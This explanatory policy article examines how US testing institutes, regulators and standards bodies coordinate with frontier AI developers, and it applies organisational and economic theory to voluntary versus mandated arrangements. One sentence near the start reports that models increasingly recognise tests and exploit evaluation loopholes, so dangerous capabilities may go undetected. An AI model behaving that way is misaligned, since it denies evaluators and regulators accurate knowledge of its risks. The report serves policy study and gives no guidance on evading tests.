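# Government-led coordination between AI developers, regulators and standards bodies: mandated and voluntary arrangements

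## The organisations involved and the range from pledge to law

In government-led coordination on AI safety, governments try to get three kinds of organisation to work together: the companies that build advanced AI, the regulators that can enforce rules on them, and the standards bodies that write technical specifications. The most important companies are frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train models at or near the highest current capability. Coordination ranges from a pledge signed at the White House to a statute with fines, and most of it still depends on consent. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management initiatives were voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of the practices into legal requirements. That shift raises a question that older industries have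 faced for decades, which is whether organisations cooperate with more or less commitment when the law compels them to than when they choose to.

### What each party holds

A frontier developer holds the model and most of what anyone knows about it, including how the company trained it and which dangerous abilities turned up in internal tests. Outsiders cannot examine an unreleased model unless the developer gives them access. The developer, for its part, lacks two things that governments have. It cannot make its competitors wait while it runs further tests, and it sees little of the classified intelligence about who might misuse a model and how. The US testing agreements of May 2026 go some way towards closing the intelligence gap, since they allow for testing in classified environments, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST is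 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the measurement agency of the US Department of Commerce.)

Regulators can demand documents, fine a company and, where a statute allows it, keep a product off the market. Their authority extends only as far as a legislature has granted it. When President Trump signed an executive order on AI testing in June 2026, Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) noted that any regulations would have to come from Congress. Regulators also do not have the models themselves, and often lack the staff to understand them. Bengio and colleagues reported that models now more commonly distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Officials who see only the finished product are poorly placed to detect this behaviour.

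Standards bodies have a procedure for reaching technical agreement. The international organisations ISO and IEC and the European committees CEN and CENELEC gather experts from competing companies, governments and universities, circulate drafts, and settle on a text that all of them can use. Without a shared text, the claim that a model "passed a safety test" has no fixed meaning, because each developer can pick its own test and pass mark. In May 2024 NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* listed the lack of standardised metrics for frontier AI, and underdeveloped methods of testing and validation, among the main problems to solve. But a standards body has no frontier models and cannot make anyone follow what it publishes, so a standard binds a company only when a law, a contract or a customer requires it.

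NIST spans these categories. It is a government agency, but it works on voluntary standards and guidelines and does not regulate AI companies. The private sector leads the formal standards process in the United States, and NIST supplies it with material. NIST's AI Consortium, a group of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations, has a task group that writes "zero drafts", early texts of standards for that process to take up, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*. It is hard to tell how much the consortium has achieved. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* observed that the agency had not publicly shared records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

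### Testing institutes

Since 2023 several governments have also set up institutes that examine AI models, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US centre now called CAISI. These institutes bring into government the technical staff that regulators often lack, and they develop test methods that standards bodies can later adopt, but they usually cannot forbid anything.

In the US version, a developer gives the centre a model before release, often with its safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see what it can do without them. The evaluators focus on risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. The developer decides what happens next, so NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the aims. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

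Some of the tests come from private evaluators. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* described one such test, DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the centre. Each question concerns knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses, and Scale withholds the data so that models cannot learn the answers in advance. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models and found that they answered in most scenarios even when they recognised a question as potentially dual-use. Such a finding gives developers a reason to act but does not oblige them to.

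The June 2026 order keeps participation voluntary. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) provides for a framework under which developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Under one clause, the section cannot be read as authorising mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, contrasts this with car safety, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. The AI centre has only ever tested systems and published results. According to the same story, by August 2026 it had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and Congress began to ask why that month.

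That silence is a serious loss for a body with no power to forbid, because publicity is one of its few ways to put pressure on a developer that ignores its findings. The centre did request public comment on a draft on 24 November 2026, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced. "Uplift" is the help a model gives users beyond what they already know. But the public cannot learn from a draft on method whether a particular model is safe.

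### The US centre's three names

The centre began under President Biden, who in October 2023 signed an executive order that gave the Department of Commerce what the department called a combination of "reporting requirements and voluntary measures". Days later the Department of Commerce (2023) announced the US AI Safety Institute, inside NIST. Its tasks were to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, to develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide environments where researchers could test for emerging risks. The 2024 strategy listed the science of AI safety first among its goals.

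On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). CAISI's new list of tasks covers "demonstrable risks" to national security, assessments of foreign AI systems, and the defence of American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. It does not contain the word "safety". Despite this change of purpose, the list still includes testing and voluntary agreements with developers, a continuity that Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) also pointed out.

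The centre's third name came from an order of 29 September 2026, in which Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that the order did not change which technologies federal law covers. By late October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The mission on its page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

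Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 that would write the centre into law. The text from the House Science Committee (2026) calls it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which would be its fourth name. Without a statute, the centre's purpose can change with the Commerce Secretary, as it did in 2025. The centre is also thinly funded, with an allocation that ABC News put at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that this will mute the centre's findings, while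 others expect it to bring more prominence and perhaps more money.

### Five steps of obligation

People usually sort arrangements into voluntary ones, which a company may refuse or leave without breaking a law, and mandates, which an authority can enforce. Those are the two ends of a scale, and much of what governments do lies between them:

- Public pledge. A company announces what it will do, and mainly its reputation suffers if it does not. Six AI companies signed such a pledge with Trump in September 2026, a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as reported by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.
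- Negotiated agreement. A company and a government body settle specific terms, such as access to a model before release. CAISI's testing agreements belong here.
- Code that eases compliance with a law. The law applies whether or not the company signs, but signing gives it an accepted way to show that it complies. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI works like this.
- Condition of a government contract. A company may refuse the condition lawfully, at the price of the business. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued, and the case was unresolved in June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.
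- Legal duty with penalties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 obliges large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The steps from pledge to law are ordered by how formally binding each obligation is, which may not match how much pressure a company feels. A large developer could absorb a $1 million penalty more easily than exclusion from the defence market, even though only the penalty is a punishment for breaking the law.

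A policy can also move along the scale while officials are drafting it. Tom's Hardware reported that an early, unsigned version of the June 2026 order would have made pre-release vetting mandatory. A later version would have had the government request up to 90 days of access, which the order Trump signed cut to 30, with participation left to the companies. Even so, Mondaq's legal analysis *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* concluded that the order appears intended to promote a result similar to mandatory approval. That reading is plausible partly because the order gives the government a role in choosing which trusted partners receive a model early, without setting criteria for the choice. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that such moves could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. A developer that expects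 this may not feel free to decline, even though participation is voluntary.

Companies sometimes favour mandatory arrangements. On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI, which had agreed to government testing in 2024, called for mandatory pre-release testing of the most powerful models by CAISI. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* attributed this to both real safety concern and commercial interest, since compulsory reviews would favour large, well-funded companies and could shut cheaper Chinese models out of the US market.

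### Committed cooperation and formal compliance

A company complies formally when it does only what the text of an arrangement requires. Committed cooperation goes beyond that minimum, requires the company to give something up, and lasts when circumstances change. Either can occur under any arrangement, from a voluntary pledge to a law. A company may tell a regulator more than a statute demands, or freely sign a pledge and then do nothing further about it. Because motives are hard to observe from outside, the distinction has to rest on conduct, and four kinds of conduct are at least partly visible.

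Membership is the easiest feature of an arrangement to establish. By June 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had all agreed to testing by CAISI. But a long list of members is weak evidence of commitment, because the companies that join may be those that already followed its terms. Crediting the arrangement with their behaviour would mistake a selection effect for an effect of the arrangement.

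How much access a company gives, and how early, is more telling. A company reveals far more by providing a model without safeguards weeks before release than by publishing a summary of its own tests. Bengio and colleagues found that 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models improve, but this count does not show whether anyone inside the companies acts on these frameworks. Secrecy makes access hard to judge from outside. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that in August 2026 the White House had no plans to publish the framework for its voluntary testing scheme. Without it, the public cannot compare what developers provide with what the government asked for.

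Costly action means giving up revenue, time or an advantage over rivals for the sake of safety. Anthropic appears to have done this in April 2026, when it limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The company gave access to roughly 50 organisations at first and widened it to about 200 in June. Forgone sales are a cost, but a restricted launch also advertises how capable a model is, and outsiders cannot easily separate the sacrifice from the publicity.

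Persistence is the hardest of the four to assess, because it shows only when politics or competition changes. The US testing agreements have been through one such change. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024, under Biden, and government testing of frontier models continued under the new administration after Commerce Secretary Lutnick removed "safety" from the centre's name and mission. But NIST disclosed in May 2026 that earlier partnerships had been renegotiated to reflect his directives.

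## Three reasons organisations cooperate: power, resources and legal duty

Developers continued to take part in government testing of frontier models under a new administration. They may have found the tests useful, or they may have worried about what officials would do if they left. If Congress had made testing compulsory, they would also have had a legal duty to stay. Sociologists and management scholars have studied such motives since the 1960s, mostly among industrial companies and public services. Their theories distinguish between the need for resources, the power of a dominant organisation and legal duty. Cooperation depends on a different condition in each case, so the motive affects whether it lasts when conditions change.

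### Need for resources

Resource dependence is the theory that organisations cooperate to obtain things they need and others hold. Howard Aldrich and Jeffrey Pfeffer published an early version in 1976, and Pfeffer and Salancik's *The External Control of Organizations* (1978) gave it the form that later scholars use. It builds on the sociologist Richard Emerson's 1962 rule that party B's power over party A equals A's dependence on B. That dependence rises with how much A wants what B controls, and falls with how easily A can get the same thing elsewhere. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry, Cobb and Aldrich, 2013) points out that one side can gain power without the other losing it, because two organisations can each control something the other needs.

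A resource-based relationship starts when an organisation lacks something critical. *Resource Dependence Theory* (Nienhüser, 2008) uses Pfeffer and Salancik's definition, under which a resource is critical to the extent that the organisation could not function without it, however small its share of total costs. By that definition, a government institute has little that is critical to a frontier developer. A developer cannot train models without chips, electricity and capital, and testing institutes supply none of these. Even classified intelligence is not critical, because a company can build and sell models without it. The institute is in a weaker position because its pre-release work depends on access to the model.

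The parties may exchange money, physical goods, information or social legitimacy. According to Wry and colleagues, Pfeffer and Salancik thought legitimacy matters mainly when the organisation conferring it also controls valuable information or materials. If so, a developer will not keep cooperating with a testing institute for long to gain its approval unless the institute also produces findings the developer can use.

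In *Dependence Asymmetry and Joint Dependence in Interorganizational Relationships*, a study of manufacturers and their suppliers, Gulati and Sytch (2007) argue that joint dependence draws partners into deeper interaction, which the logic of power alone would not predict. Cooperation lasts until one party finds another source of the resource or stops needing it. Organisations often work towards that point, because joining any collective structure means giving up some control over their own activities. Scott and Davis, in *How Do Organizations Manage Their Relations with Other Organizations*, describe ways of limiting this loss, from cultivating alternative suppliers to buying the supplier. A frontier developer that hires its own biosecurity experts similarly reduces its need for the government's.

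### Power of a dominant organisation

Emerson's rule also covers unequal relationships. If B controls what A needs and wants little in return, B can make demands that A would rather refuse. In 1975 the sociologist J. Kenneth Benson described a network of organisations as a political economy whose members pursue two scarce resources, money and authority (the recognised right to run a certain kind of programme). He argued that an organisation's position in this economy shapes its sentiments towards the others as well as its dealings with them. A developer's praise for a government partner is therefore weak evidence of commitment if the developer depends on that government for contracts.

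Such a relationship starts with a demand. The weaker party complies, and the stronger party continues to provide money or approval. Pfeffer and Salancik reported two studies of this exchange. In one, Israeli managers said how much return they would give up to invest in a government-created development area. The larger the government's share of their firm's sales, the more they were willing to give up. The other examined how willing US defence contractors were to comply with affirmative action laws on employing women. Positive replies to women seeking work correlated strongly with the contractor's dependence on the government.

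The contractor study suggests that power and legal duty are hard to separate. The law imposed the duty, but how well companies met it varied with how much government business they stood to lose. The evidence is correlational, and contractors that sold more to the government may have differed in other ways, such as having larger personnel departments.

Dominance sustains an arrangement only while the weaker party has no alternative and the stronger party can see whether it complies. Nienhüser explains that a company which gives way invites further demands, because others take its compliance as a sign that pressure works. The company therefore has a reason to evade, which it can do by appearing to have already met the demand, withholding information, or helping to define what counts as meeting the demand. Frontier developers are well placed to do all of this, since they know far more about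 their models than officials do. Nienhüser objects that Pfeffer and Salancik list the possible responses without working out systematically when an organisation complies and when it evades, so their theory does not predict when developers will evade.

The arrangement ends when the weaker party no longer depends on the dominant one, or when the dominant one loses its position. Benson's network draws its resources from legislatures, bureaus and publics outside it, so an election or a budget cut can reorder it. Other demands can also crowd out the arrangement, because a developer has to satisfy investors, customers and suppliers of computing power as well as the government, and meeting one party's demand limits what it can do for the rest. Wry and colleagues regard these conflicting demands as arguably the theory's most distinctive insight, which they say scholars have largely neglected.

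### Evidence from 147 studies

Scholars have cited resource dependence theory far more often than they have used it. Wry and colleagues examined every article in 29 leading journals that cited Pfeffer and Salancik's book between 1978 and 2011, and judged the vast majority of the citations ceremonial. Still, enough researchers have measured the relationships involved to make a meta-analysis possible, which pools the results of many studies.

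Drees and Heugens, in *Synthesizing and Extending Resource Dependence Theory*, combined 140 published and 7 unpublished studies of five ways organisations respond to dependence: sharing board members ("interlocks"), forming alliances, setting up joint ventures, bringing production in-house, and merging. Greater dependence was associated with more of all five, as the theory predicts. But the average correlations were small, from .08 for alliances to .17 for interlocks, so dependence accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation even in interlocks. Pooled correlations for rival theories are similarly small, such as .07 to .08 for institutional theory, which explains why organisations grow alike.

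Critics had complained that the theory lumps together mutual dependence (the resource motive) and power imbalance (the power motive). When Drees and Heugens separated them, each had an average correlation of .10 with forming an arrangement. Organisations seem about as likely to enter an arrangement with a partner that needs them as with one that dominates them, so the existence of an agreement is little evidence of which motive produced it.

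The results also indicate what organisations gain. Alliances, which a company can usually leave without serious legal consequences, had an average correlation of .19 with autonomy, the freedom to decide how to use one's own resources. The figure was .05 for joint ventures and .06 for mergers. Alliances also had the highest correlation with legitimacy, at .23. In a fuller statistical model, autonomy was linked to better organisational performance, but legitimacy had no significant link to it. A company that joins a visible scheme for the sake of its standing may therefore have little financial reason to do more than its standing requires. However, these studies mostly concern dealings between companies, and they measure whether arrangements form and what follows for the company, not how sincerely anyone cooperates.

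### Legal duty

A mandated relationship starts when a legislature names the parties and what they owe each other, whether or not either wants anything from the other. They exchange what the law specifies, such as reports, access or fees, and the company may receive nothing in return except the right to keep operating lawfully. Enforcement keeps the relationship going, as do the staff and budgets each side sets up to meet the duty. The relationship ends when the legislature repeals the law or a court strikes it down, but it can end in practice much earlier if the authority stops enforcing the law.

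Hall, Clark and colleagues (1977), in *Patterns of Interorganizational Relationships*, treated law as a separate basis for cooperation. They studied organisations that dealt with problem youth and sorted the relationships among them into those mandated by law, those based on a formal agreement and those that were voluntary. The relationships took different forms in the three groups, and coordination was associated with different kinds of interaction in each.

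Hall and colleagues' result means that advice drawn from voluntary partnerships may fail when a law has put the partners together, and that negotiated agreements, such as CAISI's, may follow their own pattern. It does not rank the three reasons for cooperating. The study compared existing relationships, and legislators do not choose at random which agencies to bind together, so some of the differences may come from the agencies and their tasks.

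Raelin (1980), in *A Mandated Basis of Interorganizational Relations*, argued that mandates differ from both exchange and power-dependency, and used the term "legal-political network" for one type of mandated relationship. In *A Policy Output Model of Interorganizational Relations* (1982), Raelin proposed that after legislation brings the members of such a network together, the quality of its work depends on the relations that develop among them. A law can settle who takes part but leave much of what matters for safety undecided.

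Unlike ordinary dependence, a legal mandate can bring together parties that have no use for each other. It also binds a company's competitors at the same time as the company itself, which matters a good deal in a race to release models. A sceptic could still argue that legal duty is only a form of power, since a statute works through fines and access to markets, which are resources like any other. The example of the defence contractors lends this view some support.

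### Reputation and imitation

Christine Oliver, a management scholar, drew the theories together in a 1990 review that listed six motives: necessity, asymmetry, reciprocity, efficiency, stability and legitimacy. Necessity covers legal requirements. Asymmetry is the wish to control another organisation or its resources, which is the stronger side's form of the power motive. Reciprocity (shared aims), efficiency (lower costs) and stability (fewer surprises) fit broadly within the resource motive. Legitimacy, the wish to appear proper to others, is harder to place among the three reasons, because a company can seek it without needing anything from its partner or fearing a penalty.

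*The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) describes three kinds of pressure that make organisations in the same field grow alike. Coercive pressure comes from the law and from organisations that others depend on. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy one another when nobody knows what works. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members carry the same training and standards from one employer to the next. All three could apply in AI, where companies have published similar safety frameworks, the science of testing is unsettled and researchers move between competing laboratories.

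However, conformity can be shallow. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* reports that one observation behind the article was that colourfully dressed students changed into muted business clothes in the bathrooms before job interviews. A company may likewise adopt a safety framework for show.

### The dispute over mandates

Scholars disagree about whether a legal duty strengthens cooperation or reduces it to a formality. One argument for mandates is that they secure resources. Cooperation takes money and staff time, and a voluntary programme has to compete with product work for both every year. A legal duty makes the spending hard to cut, and it lets a company's safety staff point to the statute instead of having to persuade anyone. Legislators can also attach money to the duty. Scott and Davis note that US federal and state programmes often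 require community agencies to coordinate in order to be eligible for funding. People who have to meet regularly may then find ways to help each other that they would not have looked for.

A legal duty can also reduce free riding. A developer that delays a release for testing bears the cost, while the public shares the benefit and less careful rivals take the customers, so under a voluntary arrangement the most careful company loses the most. A law that holds everyone to the same delay removes much of that disadvantage, and a company that wants to test thoroughly can afford to.

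Opponents assume that organisations defend their autonomy. If two parties have nothing to offer each other, a law that makes them meet gives them no reason to do more than it specifies. Volunteering extra information may even be unwise, since it could lead to further demands or provide evidence for a later prosecution. Companies may also switch to arrangements that the law leaves alone. Scott and Davis recount that the US Sherman Act of 1890, which restricted cartels, encouraged competitors to merge instead. Drees and Heugens similarly found that after the United States adopted new merger guidelines in 1992, dependence became more strongly linked to interlocks, alliances and joint ventures, which the rules treated more lightly. They describe companies as having fled from mergers, but their results show no significant fall in the use of mergers.

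A mandate may also strengthen the wrong people inside a developer. Resource dependence theory predicts that power inside an organisation goes to whoever can handle its most pressing problem. Nienhüser gives the example of legal departments, which probably gain influence when the law changes greatly. If lawyers take over a developer's dealings with a regulator, the regulator may receive carefully drafted documents but hear less from the engineers who know where the model fails.

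Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different groups. Suppose that, on a scale of 0 to 10, three companies voluntarily cooperate at level 8 and two others do not cooperate at all. A law then requires everyone to reach level 4. If the three stay at 8 and the two rise to 4, average cooperation among participants falls from 8 to 6.4. Yet total cooperation has risen from 24 to 32, and no company has become less committed. A critic who looks only at the average will see token compliance. If the law did the harm its opponents predict, the three willing companies would slide from 8 towards 4, so a fair test has to follow the same companies before and after the law.

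The two views lead to different expectations about the four kinds of conduct that can reveal commitment:

| Conduct | If mandates deepen cooperation | If mandates produce token compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Reluctant companies join, and willing ones stay | Membership rises too, but some companies rearrange their business to fall outside the law |
| Access | Companies share more than the text requires, and earlier | Companies share the legal minimum, close to the deadline |
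| Costly action | Companies delay or restrict releases more readily, because rivals face the same duty | Spending goes on lawyers and paperwork, and release plans do not change |
| Persistence | Practices survive weaker enforcement or repeal | Practices stop when enforcement does |

Membership is the least useful of these for settling the matter, since both sides expect it to rise. Much probably depends on whether the law provides funding and whether the regulator can tell good work from bad. If an underfunded authority can only count reports, not judge them, companies have little reason to do more than file them. Field studies of mandated networks in other sectors give some indication of how often each outcome occurs.

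### One decision under each motive

Suppose a frontier developer is deciding whether to give a testing institute its new model four weeks before release. Delaying the release would cost it $20 million, including $15 million in business lost to rivals that do not wait. All figures here are invented.

Under the resource motive, the developer shares its model because it expects the institute's findings and intelligence to be worth $30 million to it. It also has reason to provide a version without safeguards and to let the evaluators talk to its engineers, because better access produces better findings. If a private evaluator later offers most of the same information, and the value of the institute's contribution falls to $10 million, the developer stops sharing the model.

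Now suppose that the institute has nothing useful to offer, but the government buys $200 million of the developer's services. The developer estimates a 15 per cent chance of losing that business if it refuses, an expected loss of $30 million, so it again shares the model. This time it tries to give the least access that will satisfy officials, perhaps for a shorter period or to a version with the safeguards left on. A competitor with no government customers would refuse.

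Finally, suppose a law requires every developer to share its models and sets a fine of $10 million for refusing. If a developer believes its rivals will comply, it no longer expects to lose $15 million of business to them. Waiting then costs $5 million, which is less than the fine, so it complies. If it believes they will ignore the law, waiting still costs $20 million and paying the fine is cheaper. The same fine can therefore lead to general compliance or general evasion, depending on what each company expects of the others. A fine above $20 million would remove this doubt, and quick enforcement against the first company to refuse might do so too. Neither would require the developer to switch off the model's safeguards for the evaluators unless the law included that requirement. Companies that only expect such a law face a different calculation, and may bargain over a voluntary scheme to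 prevent it.

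## How the threat of regulation shapes voluntary agreements

A company that expects a law may accept a voluntary arrangement because the law would cost it more. Economists have modelled this choice mainly for pollution. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) presents an influential model in which a regulator and a firm bargain over how much pollution the firm will cut. If they fail to agree, a legislature may impose a mandate, with a fixed probability that neither side can change. The same reasoning applies when a regulator and a frontier developer bargain over safety effort, such as testing an AI model or delaying its release.

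The threat of regulation matters most where customers do not reward safety. *Mandatory vs. Voluntary Approaches to Food Safety* (Segerson, 1998) distinguishes goods whose safety buyers can judge, before or after buying them, from "credence goods", whose safety buyers cannot judge even after repeated use. Demand for credence goods does not respond to safety, so a firm that expects to escape some of the damages invests too little in it. Frontier AI resembles a credence good when it comes to rare dangers. Someone who uses a chatbot for office work cannot tell whether it would help a stranger build a weapon, and the victims may not be customers.

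### The most a developer will accept

A developer that refuses an agreement takes a gamble. With probability p the legislature passes a mandate that costs the developer M, and otherwise the developer spends nothing, so refusing costs p × M on average. If voluntary effort a costs C(a), a developer that looks only at average costs accepts any level for which

C(a) ≤ p × M

*Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) uses this condition for a firm that has done nothing before the talks. Segerson's more general condition reduces to it when safety affects neither sales nor liability and the government pays no subsidy. M may be higher than the cost of making the same effort voluntarily, because a mandate can prescribe an expensive method or require extra paperwork.

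Suppose, with invented figures, that a voluntary effort of a costs the developer a², so each extra unit costs more than the last. The mandate would require an effort of 10 at 1.25 times the voluntary cost, so its cost, M, is 1.25 × 10², or 125. If legislation has a 40 per cent chance of passing, refusing a voluntary agreement has an expected cost of 50, and the developer accepts any effort up to the square root of 50, about 7.1. If the chance is 10 per cent, the expected cost falls to 12.5 and the limit to about 3.5.

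Both limits are below the 10 that the mandate would require, but above the average effort the public could expect if the talks failed, which is 4 when the chance of legislation is 40 per cent and 1 when it is 10 per cent. Most of the difference arises because each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, so a 40 per cent chance of having to provide 10 costs the developer more on average than providing 4 for certain. Even if the mandate cost no more than voluntary effort, the developer would accept up to 6.3 when the chance is 40 per cent. Quadrupling the chance of legislation only doubles the limit, so even a small chance can have a noticeable effect.

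Benefits also raise the limit. If a testing institute offered classified intelligence worth 14 to the developer, the limit at a 40 per cent chance would rise from 7.1 to 8. The threat of regulation and the need for resources can therefore support the same agreement.

### The least a government will accept

A government obtains an effort level of 7.1 or 3.5 only if it can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the developer makes the offer, it proposes the least effort the government would prefer to seeking a law. A government that cares only about the amount of effort will accept 4 when legislation has a 40 per cent chance of passing and 1 when it has a 10 per cent chance. In the first case, the developer pays 16 instead of an expected 50.

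A government that also counts the developer's costs will accept even less voluntary effort. Suppose each unit of effort is worth 25 to the public. The mandate then has a net benefit of 250 − 125 = 125, and a 40 per cent chance of it is worth 50. A voluntary effort of about 2.2 is worth the same, because it is certain and costs the developer little.

| Chance of legislation | Most the developer accepts | Average effort if talks fail | Least a cost-conscious government accepts |
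|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 7.1 | 4 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 10 | 8 | 5 |

Fleckinger and Glachant add that a regulator needs time and staff to get a law passed. A deal avoids this effort, which further lowers the minimum the government will accept.

Reaching an agreement is therefore easier than reaching a good one. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, found that a regulator and a single firm can always find a deal that benefits both. A stronger threat of legislation generally raises the level of effort in the deal, and a strong enough threat makes the best level for society possible but does not guarantee it. If legislation has a 40 per cent chance of passing, a developer might agree to a level of 7.1 or 2.2, and outsiders who knew only that it had signed could not tell which. Developers also have an advantage in the talks because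 they know what testing costs them, while officials have to estimate it.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

The calculations so far assume that the developer keeps its word. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) drops this assumption, since almost no voluntary agreements on pollution are legally binding. If a firm breaks its promise, the regulator can only go back to the legislature and ask for the law. That takes time, and firms give less weight to future costs than to present ones. A firm may therefore sign with no intention of complying, just to delay legislation.

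In the example, a developer that counts a future cost at 80 per cent of a present one would keep a promise only if it cost 40 or less, which lowers its limit from 7.1 to 6.3. A company racing to release AI models may discount the future far more heavily, because a lead of a few months can be worth a lot.

Lobbying weakens the law that the legislature would pass, which makes legislation a poorer alternative to a voluntary agreement, but it also weakens the punishment for breaking the agreement. Glachant concludes that agreements do better than laws when lobbying has little influence and the firm is patient, or when lobbying has great influence and the firm is impatient.

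The threat of regulation also has to last after firms comply. Segerson and Wu (2006), in *Nonpoint pollution control*, modelled farmers who can avoid a tax on water pollution by meeting a target voluntarily. If the farmers can reverse their measures, and the threat ends once they have met the target, they make no effort in the next period. AI safety testing is also easy to reverse, since a developer that let government evaluators test one model can withhold the next.

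Political scientists call a standing threat of regulation the "shadow of hierarchy". In 2008 Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert published case studies of self-regulation in the European plastics and paper industries, and concluded that the prospect of legislation had been important in bringing it about. The cases suggest that the threat works in practice as well as in economic theory. However, because both industries did regulate themselves, the cases do not show how often such a threat fails.

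A government also has to make the threat of regulation believable. Stahn points out in *Voluntary management of fisheries under the threat of uncertain legislation* that a threatened policy, unlike one in force, still has to pass through a legislative process. A government with a deadlocked legislature will struggle to use that threat to secure an agreement, although it is also the most likely to need voluntary cooperation.

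### Free riding among several developers

When a government threatens a whole industry with regulation, each company has a reason to leave the effort to the others. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, illustrate this with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. The regulator wants total emissions to fall from 20 to 16, and will impose a tax of $4 per unit if the firms do not achieve this voluntarily. If both take part, each emits 8 and earns $96. If only one takes part, it cuts its emissions to 6 and earns $84, while the other still earns $100. If neither does, each pays the tax and is left with $64.

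Each firm would rather make the whole cut alone than pay the tax, but would prefer that the other firm make it. The stable result is that one firm makes the whole cut. This meets the target but costs $16 in lost profit, while sharing the cut would have cost $8. With a stricter target of 12 units, a firm that acted alone would earn $36, the same as it would have left after paying the higher tax needed to reach that target. It would gain nothing by acting alone, so the agreement may collapse.

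Free riding is probably more dangerous in AI than in this example, because one firm's emission cuts can make up for another's pollution, but one developer's thorough testing does not make a rival's untested model safer. If legislators lose interest once the largest developers have signed up, the risk from the other developers remains.

One remedy is a rule that an agreement takes effect only when enough companies have joined. *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets* shows that when non-signatories share some of the benefits but signatories gain more, an agreement can hold only with such a rule. However, *A bargaining model of voluntary environmental agreements* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2002) found that when a regulator negotiates with the whole industry at once, the firm most hostile to environmental controls essentially determines the outcome. CAISI negotiates with developers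 separately, which may limit this problem but makes it harder for outsiders to know whether the developers all accepted similar terms.

### Voluntary action that makes a law less likely

Segerson and Miceli treat the probability of legislation as fixed, but companies can reduce it. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, a firm can act on its own before any talks begin. Once the firm has dealt with part of the problem, the regulator has less to gain from a law and puts less work into getting one passed.

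Suppose that the developer in the example makes an effort of 2 without being asked, and that this reduces the chance of legislation from 40 to 30 per cent. If it then refuses an agreement, it has a 30 per cent chance of paying 125 and a 70 per cent chance of paying only 4, the cost of its early effort. Its expected cost is 40.3, so the most effort the government can get it to agree to falls from 7.1 to 6.3. Fleckinger and Glachant conclude that such early action makes society worse off if a voluntary agreement follows, but better off if the regulator can only legislate.

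This conclusion depends on the order of events. In a 2003 model by Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell, the legislature considers a tax before the regulator offers an agreement. Fleckinger and Glachant report that, in this model, early action by firms benefits society, but the government's voluntary programme may harm it.

Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, suggests that governments may use voluntary programmes, which offer firms modest technical help and good publicity, because political opposition has made a tax impossible. In that case, a voluntary agreement is a sign that the threat of regulation was weak, and the firms that sign it give up little. A testing agreement with a frontier developer could follow from either a strong threat or a weak one, so its existence does not show that the developer feared a law.

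### The US sequence of April to June 2026

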